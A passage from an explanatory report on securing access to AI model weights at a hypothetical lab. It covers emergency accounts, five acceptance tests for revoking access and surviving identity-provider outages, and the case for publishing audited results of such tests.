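Together, these measures make it unlikely that one theft or outage will affect every environment, though none removes the risk entirely. They also take far less work than maintaining 1,800 separate accounts.

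### Emergency accounts

An emergency account lets someone log in without the identity provider to repair it when it fails. Its credential stays sealed until then. Larkfield could create two such accounts for each environment, in case one fails, and keep their credentials on hardware keys in separate safes. Opening a safe should take two people. Each account should be able to repair the login system but not read the weights. Any use of an account should immediately alert people outside the team that uses it, and the lab should replace the credential afterwards.

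(Isambard-AI's accounts of last resort aren't emergency accounts in this sense, because they are for ordinary users.)

An emergency account is useful only if it doesn't depend on whatever has failed. During Amazon's October 2025 outage, some customers couldn't log in to the console in other regions even with their root credential, the owner's login that many companies keep for emergencies. The repair instructions may also be on an internal website that requires the normal login, or the network connection to the cluster may need a certificate from the issuer that has failed. The lab can find these dependencies only by logging in with the emergency account while the normal system is switched off.

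These accounts also weaken the rest of the access model, because they are the kind of powerful, permanent credential the lab has been trying to remove. Disabling Maria's identity does not revoke an emergency key she once held. Larkfield should include the key in the removal list and replace it whenever someone with access to it leaves.

### Five acceptance tests

Larkfield can test its access model by trying to break it. Someone who didn't build the system should do this in every environment, before the lab sends weights to a new supplier and at least twice a year after that.

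| Action | Passing result | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Give a test user access everywhere, open an SSH session, start a job, disable the user, and try each route every minute | every route closes within the time the formula predicts, and nobody has to remember an extra step | a forgotten local account, a session nobody ended, or a longer chain of credentials than the lab thought |
| Save a token, wait until it expires, and present it again | the service refuses it and logs the attempt | a slow clock, a stored decision, or software that doesn't check expiry |
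| Ask for a certificate and a model key from a server that isn't on the approved list, then from an approved server with altered start-up software | both servers get nothing, and an alert appears | the lab identifies programs but not machines, or someone has made the list of approved measurements too broad |
| Treat one supplier as lost: revoke its machines' identities and its staff's access, and close its network links | within hours, nothing at that supplier can reach the lab's other systems, and jobs elsewhere continue | a permanent key somebody copied there, or a hidden dependence on that supplier |
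| Block all access to the identity provider for three hours | running jobs continue, new requests for weights stop when stored decisions expire, and the emergency account works | a circular dependency, credentials too short for a realistic outage, or an emergency account that needs the normal login |

Many services accept a token for a few minutes after it expires, to allow for differences between clocks, so the tester should wait longer than that before trying the token, then try again an hour later. The three-hour test without the identity provider lasts about twice as long as either failure of Amazon's token service, but is much shorter than Microsoft's three days of trouble in 2026. The lab should try the last two tests on a small cluster first, since a failure on the main one could stop thousands of accelerators.

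For the first test, the tester should record the last successful attempt on each route, because an average would hide a route that stayed open. Segat proposes a similar measure for organisations that share identities, which is the time from removing a member until none of its programs can reach anyone. The design hasn't been built, so there are no results to compare with.

### What labs publish

No frontier lab seems to publish results from tests like these. Anthropic has listed the controls that protect its weights, with some of the exceptions blacked out, and OpenAI has described how it reduced standing access. Neither has said how long a removed employee's access lasts, how many of its environments it has tested, or whether it has ever practised cutting off a supplier. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the controls work on the newest rented cluster, where they are most likely to fail.

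Cloud companies are a little better at reporting outages. In AWS's *Post-Event Summaries*, Amazon commits to publishing a report after every major failure and keeping it online for at least five years. The October 2025 report gives times to the minute, so readers can work out how the outage would have affected a credential that expires after an hour. Customers would notice such an outage anyway, so Amazon loses little by explaining it. A lab has little reason to disclose that a former employee's account still works, because nobody outside the lab would notice.

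Even a company's honest account of its own security can be wrong. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how Storm-0558 had probably obtained the key. It soon realised that it had no evidence for an important part of that explanation, but corrected it only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board could ask those questions because Microsoft gave it documents and interviews. The board recommended that a US agency check every year which protections the big cloud companies use, and publish the findings.

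A similar yearly check would suit AI labs. An outside examiner could watch the five tests and publish the date, the number of environments covered and the longest time a removed user kept access. An attacker would learn very little from those figures, but customers and governments could see whether the lab can do what it promises in its security policy.
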